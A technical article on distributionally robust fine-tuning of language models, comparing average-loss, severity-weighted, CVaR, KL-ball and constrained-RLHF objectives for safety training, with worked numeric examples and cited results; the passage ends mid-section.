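# Distributionally robust fine-tuning: training language models on the hardest and most harmful prompts

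## Training on average loss and training for the worst case

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In fine-tuning, which comes next, developers adjust the same parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) on a much smaller set of chosen examples, until the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines requests that its developer considers dangerous. In the simplest form, each example pairs a prompt that a user might send with a target response that the developer wants the model to produce.

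Ordinary fine-tuning weights every example equally and minimises the average error. Distributionally robust fine-tuning gives more weight to prompts on which the model does badly, to whole categories of such prompts, or to prompts that a second model writes to make the first one fail. It does this because a model can have a low average error and still fail on rare prompts, and some of those failures do a great deal of harm.

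### Loss on one prompt and loss on average

Training needs a number for how badly the model does on each example, the loss. Where there is a target response, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. A target with a probability of about 90% has a loss of 0.1, one with 37% a loss of 1.0, and one with just under 2% a loss of 4.0. (For longer responses developers usually average the loss over the pieces of text in the response, so these percentages then describe a typical piece.)

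Other kinds of fine-tuning have no single target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems this way and uses the mean loss over four sampled responses as the prompt's loss. Most of the arguments about weighting apply as long as every prompt has a loss and a lower loss means a better model.

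Average-loss training, which statisticians know as empirical risk minimization, chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the mean loss over the $n$ training prompts as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ its target response and $\ell$ the loss. Take an invented safety set of ten prompts in three harm categories, with the losses that some partly trained model has on them:

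| Harm category | Losses |
|---|---|
| Violence | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 4.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Fraud | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 |

The losses add up to 6.6, so the average is 0.66. Without the violence prompt at 4.0 the other nine would average 0.29.

A loss of 4.0 is easy to notice in a set of ten prompts, and training on average loss would work to reduce it, since it makes up about three-fifths of the total. In a set of a hundred thousand prompts, the same loss adds only 0.00004 to the average. Real traffic is more like the larger set. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a training set mirrored that traffic and the loss on every such message rose by 2, the average would rise by 0.001, which a developer watching only the average would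 probably dismiss as noise.

OpenAI therefore supplements traffic data with tests on conversations it picked as likely to draw out a bad response. It warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 as behaving as desired 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

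A model trained on average loss can also do badly on ordinary inputs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" appeared mostly in contradictions, so a model could do well by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. They divided the examples into six groups by correct answer and whether a negation word was present. The model trained on average loss got 82.5% of test examples right overall, but 65.7% in its worst group.

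### The worst case over a set of distributions

An average loss depends on the prompt distribution, which is the probability of each prompt reaching the model. Average-loss training gives each of the $n$ prompts in the training set probability $1/n$. In use, the probabilities will differ, and the prompts may differ slightly too. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* that small shifts in wording, format or language can cause surprisingly large failures, especially on problems that take several steps of reasoning.

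Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) handles this by refusing to settle on one distribution. The developer states a set of distributions that seem possible, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, and trains for the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(x, y; \theta)\right]$$

The formula takes the expected loss under a distribution $Q$, maximizes it over every $Q$ in the set, and minimizes that maximum over the model's parameters. Training usually alternates between these two optimization steps. It holds the model fixed while shifting weight towards the prompts with high loss, then holds the prompt weights fixed while updating the model to reduce the weighted loss. It then measures the losses again and repeats the process.

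*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It places DRO between two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and optimises the expected result, as average-loss training does. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome in a set, which for a language model would mean training only for the one worst prompt.

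How well DRO works in practice depends almost entirely on the choice of ambiguity set. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) explain in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if the set contains the distribution the model will meet in use, the expected loss in use cannot exceed the worst-case loss over the set. This bound is not guaranteed if the set leaves out that distribution. But if the set is enormous, it will contain distributions on which no model can do well, and training will focus on those.

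The most common choice is a ball, which Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, write as all distributions $Q$ with $D(Q, P_0) \le \epsilon$. The centre $P_0$ is the developer's best guess at the distribution, normally the training set with equal weight on each example. $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and the radius $\epsilon$ limits how far the worst case can be from the centre. At radius zero the ball contains only the centre, so if the centre is the equally weighted training set, the objective is the average training loss. A developer who thinks self-harm prompts are too scarce in the training data can also give them a larger share of $P_0$, which changes the distributions among which the worst case is sought.

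Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for $D$. It is the average, under $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of a case's probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P_0$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite if $Q$ gives any weight to cases that have zero probability under $P_0$.

Under equal weights, the expected loss over the ten prompts is 0.66. If $Q$ doubles the probability of the prompt with loss 4.0 from 0.1 to 0.2 and shares the remaining 0.8 equally among the other nine, the expected loss rises to 1.03. If $Q$ puts all the probability on that prompt, the expected loss rises to 4.0. The KL divergence from equal weights is about 0.04 in the first case and about 2.3 in the second, so a radius of 0.1 allows the first distribution but not the second. A small radius therefore allows only a moderate shift of weight towards high-loss prompts,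 while a radius of about 2.3 or more allows the objective to depend on a single prompt.

When the centre is the training set with equal weights, every $Q$ at a finite KL divergence from it only reweights the ten prompts already there, so increasing the radius never adds an eleventh. Chen and Paschalidis warn that this restriction could hurt performance on new data. It is a serious limit for safety training, because people who want to misuse a model will look for wordings that its developer did not think of.

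Two other worst cases are common in this literature. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is here the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases; with $\alpha$ at 20%, it is the mean of the two highest losses out of the ten. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) treats it as one of a family of DRO objectives in which the ambiguity set is a ball around the training distribution. In group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to BERT, the ambiguity set is all mixtures of groups that the developer has defined beforehand. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, which is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so the objective equals that group's loss.

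The cases can be segments of a response instead of whole prompts. Jin and colleagues build their ambiguity sets over such segments, so that the difficult parts of a solution count for more. They report that their method scores 4.4 percentage points higher on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with DRO than without it.

### Hard prompts and high-harm prompts

A developer who proposes to "upweight dangerous prompts" may mean fixing each prompt's weight before training, according to how much damage a wrong answer would do. The developer may also mean letting the weight follow the model's current loss, so that it rises on prompts where the model is failing and falls once the model has learned them. Plain DRO uses the second method, and its formula doesn't account for harm unless the developer writes harm into the loss or the ambiguity set.

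A high-harm prompt (one on which a wrong answer would do serious damage) need not be a hard prompt (one on which the current model has high loss). If somebody asks a chatbot outright for instructions for making a nerve agent, a full answer could do extreme damage, but almost any safety-trained model will refuse, so the loss is close to zero. If somebody asks for the attendance at a minor football match in 1934, the model very likely cannot give the correct figure, so the loss on the correct answer is high, but a wrong answer harms nobody. Weighting prompts by severity therefore gives a large weight to the nerve agent request and almost none to the football question, while weighting them by loss does the reverse.

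Developers' own tests confirm that most bluntly harmful requests are easy for models to handle. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (August 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules and refused 0.08% of benign ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 still handled single harmful requests safely at high rates and had among the fewest needless refusals of any recent model.

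A prompt's difficulty depends on the model and can change over time, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that this newer model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The harm from a bad answer stays much the same, which is some reason to keep weight on dangerous prompts that the model already handles well. Weights based purely on loss will not do this.

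When all errors are about equally harmful, training can ignore harm without losing anything. Panaganti and colleagues sort mathematics problems into bins by how often at least one of eight attempts by the current model succeeds, and give more weight to bins with high average loss. Problems change bins as the model improves. Across three model sizes, the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was on average 10.6% higher, in relative terms, than with uniform weights. This result supports adaptive weights for hard problems, but it does not show how to train a model when one wrong answer in a thousand could help kill someone.

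Safety methods sometimes combine the two ideas without distinguishing them. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), for example, describes a method for keeping a model safe while it learns a new task. During training, a second model, the safety critic, produces a score between 0 and 1, and a high score strengthens a penalty that holds the model close to a fixed reference version of itself. The extra weight thus goes to the penalty, not to the prompt. The score is meant to capture how unsafe "the current training example or model behavior" is. But if the model firmly refuses a request for a nerve agent, the example is dangerous while the behaviour is safe, so it matters which of the two the critic scores.

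A simple way to combine the ideas explicitly is to multiply each loss by a severity score and take the worst case of the product. The developer then has to supply the scores, and a tenfold increase in severity counts the same as a tenfold increase in loss.

High loss can also come from label noise, meaning a wrong target, preference or harm label in the training data. The violence prompt with a loss of 4.0 could have either of two explanations. The user may have hidden a request for help with an attack inside a piece of fiction, and the model is likely to comply even though the target response is a refusal. That would be a dangerous failure, and the prompt should get as much weight as possible. Or the user may have asked how a medieval siege worked, and an annotator labeled the question as violence and wrote a refusal as the target. In that case the model gives the refusal a low probability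 because there is no good reason to refuse, and extra weight would teach it a mistake.

The 4.0 prompt has the same loss in both stories, so the example leaves open which one is true. Zhai and colleagues observe that DRO puts more weight on instances with higher loss, and that outliers, including wrongly labeled instances, tend to have higher loss. Careful annotation can't be relied on to settle every case. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses in mental-health conversations, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

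### Four positions and four disagreements

The main approaches differ in the ambiguity set they choose. Supporters of fixed weights use a single distribution and set its probabilities according to how severe a failure would be and the need to cover every kind of harm. They trust human judgement of harm more than the model's loss.

Other methods give more weight to the hardest prompts, whichever those turn out to be. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this in safety training because uniform averaging can underweight rare adversarial examples with high loss, which are often the most informative failures. Its method, WARDEN, minimizes the worst-case loss over distributions within a set radius of the training data.

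A third camp focuses on the worst groups, such as harm categories, because they think high loss across a whole category is better evidence of a real weakness than high loss on one prompt. Methods can also combine groups with other ambiguity sets. *TPO* (2026), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, has separate radii for groups, prompts and preferences.

The remaining option is to have an attacker, which can be a model or a procedure, write training prompts meant to cause failures in the model being trained, the defender. Michel and colleagues took a step in this direction when they made the worst-case distribution a language model, the "second player" of their title. Their classifier still learned from reweighted examples in the original training set, whereas an attacker can write prompts that aren't in that set.

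People who hold these positions disagree partly about which prompt distributions an attacker covers. The attacker can train the defender only against the failures it finds, and the prompts that cause those failures may not resemble what users or real adversaries send. People also disagree about whether the hardest prompts are informative or mislabelled, which is the puzzle of the 4.0 prompt on a larger scale.

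It is also unclear whether weighting training examples differently changes what a large model learns at all. Sagawa and colleagues note that a model with zero loss on every training example minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so the two objectives no longer conflict on the training set.

Giving harmful prompts more weight in training may make models refuse harmless prompts that resemble them, a problem called over-refusal. To guard against this, WARDEN relies on a loss that also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

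## Averaging with fixed weights for severity and coverage

A developer who knew how often each prompt arrives, and how much damage a harmful answer to it would do, would have little need of a worst case. The expected harm from a model with parameters $\theta$ would be

$$H(\theta) = \sum_x p(x)\, s(x)\, f(x;\theta)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ in use, $s(x)$ is the damage a harmful answer would do, and $f(x;\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives one. This is a weighted average of failure rates. If the weights $p(x)s(x)$ don't depend on the model, the developer can fix them before training, and minimizing the average takes no adversary.

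An average with fixed weights can still account for rare prompts. In the invented figures below, requests for a nerve agent are one in a million prompts but carry about 90% of the total weight.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts per million | Damage from one harmful answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an insult | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Sign of suicidal intent | 500 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Request for a nerve agent | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

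Training minimizes losses instead of failure rates, but a low loss on a safe target response limits the failure rate. If the model gives the safe target response probability $\pi$, it gives a harmful response with probability at most $1-\pi$, which is never more than the loss $-\log \pi$. Lowering the severity-weighted loss therefore lowers an upper bound on expected harm. The bound can be very loose, because a model that refuses in different words from the target has a high loss but does no harm.

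Some developers of specialised models already weight the loss by severity. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which deals with air traffic instructions, multiplies the loss on an example by 2.0 if its risk is extreme, 1.5 if critical, 1.0 if high, and 0.7 if the instruction contains no error. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) computes the multiplier from the estimated probabilities that a case is critical, neutral or non-critical. The largest air traffic multiplier is less than three times the smallest, but the harm from a nerve agent is far more than three times the harm from an insult.

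### How many examples each objective uses

An average also makes better use of a limited set of prompts. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, only the 100 or so with the highest loss contribute to the CVaR gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves the parameters. In a training batch of 64 prompts, only about three would contribute. The standard error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If gradients vary as much among the highest-loss prompts as among all 2,000, the standard error of the CVaR gradient is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times that of the average, and the developer would need 40,000 prompts to match the average's precision.

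*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same $1/\alpha$ loss of sample efficiency for reinforcement learning. The gradient estimate is also somewhat biased, because the cut-off for the worst 5% has to come from the same sample, but *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) proves that it converges to the true gradient as the sample grows.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) points out that a small $\alpha$ can also make the gradient vanish. This can happen when a judge only passes or fails responses. If 8% of responses fail, the worst 5% are all failures, and they still are if the failure rate drops to 6%. CVaR is the same in both cases, so it provides no gradient for training, while the average improves.

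The sample-size argument is weaker than the factor of 4.5 suggests, though. If the model already firmly refuses 1,900 of the 2,000 prompts, those prompts have gradients near zero, and including them teaches it very little. Large severity weights also reduce the effective sample size. An average with weights $w_i$ is about as precise as an unweighted one over $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ examples, again assuming equal variance. If 100 of the 2,000 prompts have weight 2.0 and the rest 0.7, that is about 1,760 examples. If the 100 have weight 100 and the rest 1, it is about 141, hardly better than CVaR.

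A developer can avoid most of this problem by collecting many severe prompts instead of putting very large weights on a few. A developer using CVaR could similarly sample directly from the worst cases, but would have to find them first.

### Fixed proportions in practice

In most safety training that relies on an average, the developer decides how many harmful, adversarial and ordinary prompts to include, then minimizes the plain average loss. Doubling the number of adversarial prompts has roughly the same effect as doubling their weight, and it has the advantage of adding new wordings.

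The WildJailbreak dataset, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), is divided in a typical way. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes four parts: direct harmful requests, harmful requests hidden in convoluted framings, and two sets of harmless prompts, one resembling each harmful kind, to limit over-refusal.

Adding the harmless look-alikes reduced the safety gain from fine-tuning. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took adversarial prompts that sometimes drew a harmful response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned the model on a random half of them. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 3.1%. When they added an equal number of harmless look-alikes, it fell only to 7.9%.

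*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the complete recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. For both, the safety prompts used in supervised fine-tuning (training on target responses) come from the same three datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

| Training stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share |
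|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, preference tuning | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Think 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |

To choose the mixture for supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team started from a base set of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and measured the effect. For Instruct, adding safety data lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0 and a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. For Think, it raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9. None of these benchmarks measures safety, so the ablations give an idea of how safety data affects other abilities but don't show whether 5% is enough.

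For preference tuning, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the team wrote nine candidate mixtures based on "expert intuition" and tested them to choose the best. The testing was necessary because intuition could be wrong; for example, adding more code prompts made the model worse at code. Choosing proportions this way is very different from using the formula for expected harm, in which each weight is a frequency multiplied by an amount of damage.

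Safety scores also depend on more than the safety share. The final 7B Instruct model scored 87.6 on the team's safety tests and the final 7B Think model scored 70.7, despite similar shares and the same source datasets. The 32B Think model's score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the team extended reinforcement learning on the same data from 750 steps to 2,300.

Other recipes disagree about the right proportion:

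- *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses two benign prompts for every harmful one.
- In *ReSI* (2026), the first stage for a Qwen model has 14,481 harmful prompts and 4,098 benign ones, while later stages have nearly equal numbers.
- *GR-SAP* (2026) mixes safety data into fine-tuning for other tasks and gets its best results at 10%. As the share approached 30%, the harmfulness score of a Llama 3 model trained on school mathematics rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.
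- *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports stable results anywhere between 10% and 100%.

*DataRx* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the disagreement. With one safety dataset, adding more of it made models less safe, probably because the examples were noisy. With a better one, a small amount helped a lot and further additions sometimes hurt, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk. A proportion that works for one model and dataset is therefore weak evidence about another. (Some methods learn the proportions during training instead.)

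### When good answers pay for bad ones

The main objection to averaging is that good behaviour on many prompts can offset failures on a few. This is clearest when safety is a constraint in training. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score its cost, where a cost of zero or less means the response is safe. The method maximizes helpfulness subject to the constraint that the expected cost is at most zero.

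Suppose that the prompt with loss 4.0 in the earlier ten-prompt safety set really is a disguised request for help with an attack. The model answers the other nine prompts very cautiously, at a cost of −2 each, and always gives the attacker the help he wants, at a cost of 9. The total is −18 + 9 = −9, so the average cost is −0.9 and the model satisfies the constraint. It would still satisfy the constraint if the cost of the answer to the attacker were nearly twice as high.

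A limit on the average failure rate has a similar weakness. If a developer allows an average of 1% over a hundred equally likely prompts, the model can fail every time on one prompt and still meet the limit, as long as it never fails on the others.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". One experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Because the average already met Safe RLHF's constraint, the constraint added no further pressure toward safety, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

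Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), gives no credit for being safer than necessary. It replaces each cost $C(x,y)$ with $\max\{C(x,y), 0\}$, so a safe response counts as zero however cautious it is:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(x,y), 0\}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, and the KL term, with strength $\beta$, keeps the model $\pi_\theta$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If even one response the model might give has a positive cost, the last expectation is positive and the maximum over $\lambda$ is infinite. The minimum is therefore among models with no violations, if such models exist. In the ten-prompt example, the last expectation is 0.9, and caution on the other nine prompts can't reduce it.

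In each training step, the algorithm samples responses and classes those with a cost above zero as unsafe. It trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone. On the unsafe ones, it balances helpfulness against cost, with $\lambda$ as the weight on cost. It then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the average violation, up to a cap of 15 in one experiment and 80 in another, and never lowers it. The cap keeps the penalty finite, so the formula's guarantee of no violations doesn't carry over to the trained model.

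Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains for helpfulness and safety in turn and, like Safe RLHF, constrains only the expected cost. They scored safety with the cost model and with GPT-4o, using mostly different prompts for each.

| Starting model | Method | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
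| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The GPT-4o column deserves more trust than the cost model's scores, because the same cost model supplied the training signal. RePO also leads by a wide margin in the GPT-4o column, though GPT-4o still rated more than a quarter of its responses unsafe. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but rectification was not the only difference. On Llama, they trained RePO with a learning rate two and a half times that of Safe RLHF, and on Alpaca, they compared it with a Safe RLHF model that others had already trained.

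### Repairing the average

Giving the attack prompt more weight in the constraint makes a failure on it harder to offset, but the model can still offset it as long as caution on other prompts earns credit. In the ten-prompt example, any weight above 2 on the attack prompt breaks the constraint, because its cost of 9 then counts for more than 18, while the other nine prompts total −18. At a weight of 3, the model can satisfy the constraint again by moving each of those nine from −2 to −3.

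A fixed-weight average can also use rectification. RePO's penalty is an average over prompts, in which ten violations of size 1 count the same as one of size 10. Multiplying each violation by a fixed severity score would give an average harm with no negative terms, much like the $H(\theta)$ of the opening formula. I would distinguish averaging from DRO by whether anyone can know the weights beforehand, rather than by rectification.

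Better data can also make training on an average loss safer, without any adversary. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces declines in safety to particular training examples and filters them out of a general fine-tuning set. On a small Qwen model, this lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated attack, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Removing examples at random or letting a language model choose them didn't help, so the gain depends on which examples are removed.

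The reply fails when the developer doesn't know how severe the failures are. Suppose the developer in the first table underestimates the damage from a nerve agent by a factor of 100. The nerve agent's share of the total weight drops from 90% to 8%, and training shifts towards other prompts. Rating scales don't supply the missing numbers. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a model grades responses on four levels, from negligible to high, that combine severity with likelihood. The top level includes both responses with high worst-case severity and responses likely to cause moderate harm. A developer can rank failures with such a scale, but the formula also requires an estimate of how many moderate harms equal one catastrophe.

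Averaging with fixed weights also fails when users change their prompts in response to the model. The probability $p(x)$ then depends on $\theta$, and weights measured on last month's traffic go out of date. A disguised request may be one prompt in a hundred million until somebody posts the wording online, and one in ten thousand a week later. Peng and colleagues recall Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racial slurs under the influence of hostile users. Distributional adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for such users by drawing attacks from a wider distribution than the fixed training set. Even if a model fails on only 1% of prompts, an attacker who has found one of them succeeds every time.

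## Giving more weight to the individual prompts with the highest loss

Weighting each prompt according to the model's current loss on it can help with failures that nobody anticipated, which fixed weights can't do. The developer only has to choose how far the weights may move, without estimating the damage from each answer or sorting the prompts into categories.

This approach also offers a guarantee that the average loss does not. If the mean loss over the worst 20% of training prompts is 2.5, then no group that makes up at least 20% of the training prompts can have a mean loss above 2.5, because even a group consisting entirely of the worst prompts would only reach that figure. This limit applies to every group of that size, such as prompts in Welsh or requests disguised as fiction, and the developer doesn't have to name the groups.

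### A cap on each prompt's weight

CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of prompts, is the worst case when no prompt may receive more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. With $n$ equally weighted training prompts, the ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \Big\{ Q : \; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1 \Big\}$$

where $q_i$ is the weight of prompt $i$. To find the worst distribution in this set, give the prompt with the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then do the same for the next highest, and stop when the weights add up to 1. In the ten-prompt safety set with $\alpha = 0.2$, the cap is 0.5. The prompts with losses 4.0 and 1.0 get half the weight each, the other eight get none, and the expected loss is 2.5.

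Finding the worst 20% of a large training set this way would mean running the model on every prompt before each update. An equivalent formula avoids the ranking:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, and $\eta$ acts as a threshold on the loss. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, credit the formula to work by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev in 2000. The proof is short. For any $Q$ in the set and any $\eta$,

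$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;=\; \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta) \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

because dropping the negative terms and raising the remaining weights to the cap can only increase the sum. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, whatever the value of $\eta$. The bound is exact when every prompt with a loss above $\eta$ has the maximum weight and every prompt below it has none. In the example, any $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1.0 achieves this. At $\eta = 1.0$ the formula gives $1.0 + 0.3/0.2 = 2.5$, while at $\eta = 0$ it gives 3.3 and at $\eta = 2.0$ it gives 3.0.

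We can treat $\eta$ as one more parameter and update it by gradient descent on each batch. Prompts with losses below $\eta$ contribute nothing to the model's gradient, and those above it count $1/\alpha$ times as much as in an ordinary average.

CVaR gives equal weight to every prompt in the high-loss tail. If the tail includes one prompt with loss 1.0 and another with loss 4.0, both get the same weight, and they still would if the second loss were 40.

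### Exponential weights

With a KL ball of radius $\epsilon$, the weights depend on the size of the loss. To derive them, it is easier to start with a penalty on the KL divergence from equal weights than with a limit on it. Choose a positive number $\tau$, the temperature, and maximize the expected loss minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. The solution is a set of exponential weights:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

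To check this, call the distribution with these weights $Q_\tau$ and the equally weighted one $P_0$. Taking the logarithm of the weights and rearranging gives, for every distribution $Q$ over the prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) \;=\; \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\tau)$$

Only the last term on the right depends on $Q$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $Q = Q_\tau$.

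The same identity gives the answer for a fixed radius. If $Q$ is in the ball, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) \le \epsilon$, so its expected loss is at most $\tau\epsilon$ plus the logarithmic term. This is true at every temperature, and the lowest of these bounds is the worst case itself:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_0)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\tau > 0} \Big\{ \tau\epsilon + \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big) \Big\}$$

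At the best temperature, the exponential weights lie exactly on the edge of the ball. If the radius is large enough to put all the weight on the hardest prompt, the temperature goes to zero. Jin and colleagues prove this result for their own method and cite Hu and Hong (2012) for it. The expression on the right, called a log-sum-exp, replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number.

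For a given set of losses, a larger radius means a lower temperature. The table shows several weightings of the ten prompts. The last column is the effective sample size, calculated the same way as for the severity weights. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Weighting | KL from equal weights | Weight on loss 4.0 | Weight on loss 1.0 | Expected loss | Effective prompts |
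|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.66 | 10 |
| Temperature 3.3 | 0.10 | 25% | 10% | 1.25 | 7.9 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.34 | 41% | 9% | 1.85 | 4.8 |
| Temperature 1 | 1.42 | 81% | 4% | 3.32 | 1.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1.61 | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 2 |

Fixing the radius instead of the temperature limits how much weight a single prompt can get. If the highest loss rises from 4.0 to 8.0, that prompt's weight rises from 41% to 84% at a fixed temperature of 2. With the radius fixed at 0.34, its weight can't exceed about 42%, however high the loss goes. The drawback of a fixed radius is that when all the losses are small and nearly equal, the temperature drops until the prompt with the largest loss still gets extra weight, even if the differences are meaningless.

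The radius also determines which groups have a worst-case guarantee. Moving all the weight onto a group that makes up a share $s$ of the prompts takes a KL divergence of $\log(1/s)$. A radius of 1.61 is enough for any group with at least 20% of the prompts, as with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. A radius of 0.1 is enough only for groups with about 90% or more. Developers who use a radius that small get almost no worst-case protection for rare prompts, so any benefit has to come from how the extra weight affects training.

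Jin and colleagues use an even smaller KL radius, 0.01, over segments of a response. They split the response wherever the model gave a token (a piece of text) a probability below 5%, since such points often mark a new step in the reasoning. The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 mentioned earlier came from their version that uses Pearson's $\chi^2$ divergence instead of KL. With $\chi^2$, the worst case is at most the mean loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. Their KL version gained only 0.8 points on MATH-500, but 4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The $\chi^2$ method scored 22.4% on MATH-500 when it weighted segments and 18.6% when it weighted whole responses. Each figure comes from a single training run, and none of the tests measures safety.

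### Rare prompts and rare responses

When training uses a fixed target response for each prompt, each prompt has one loss. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its responses, so the same prompt may get nine safe answers and one harmful one. "The worst 10%" could then mean the worst prompts or the worst responses.

Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The tail over prompts takes each prompt's mean cost and then looks at the worst prompts:

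$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\,x}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

The tail over responses looks at the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts:

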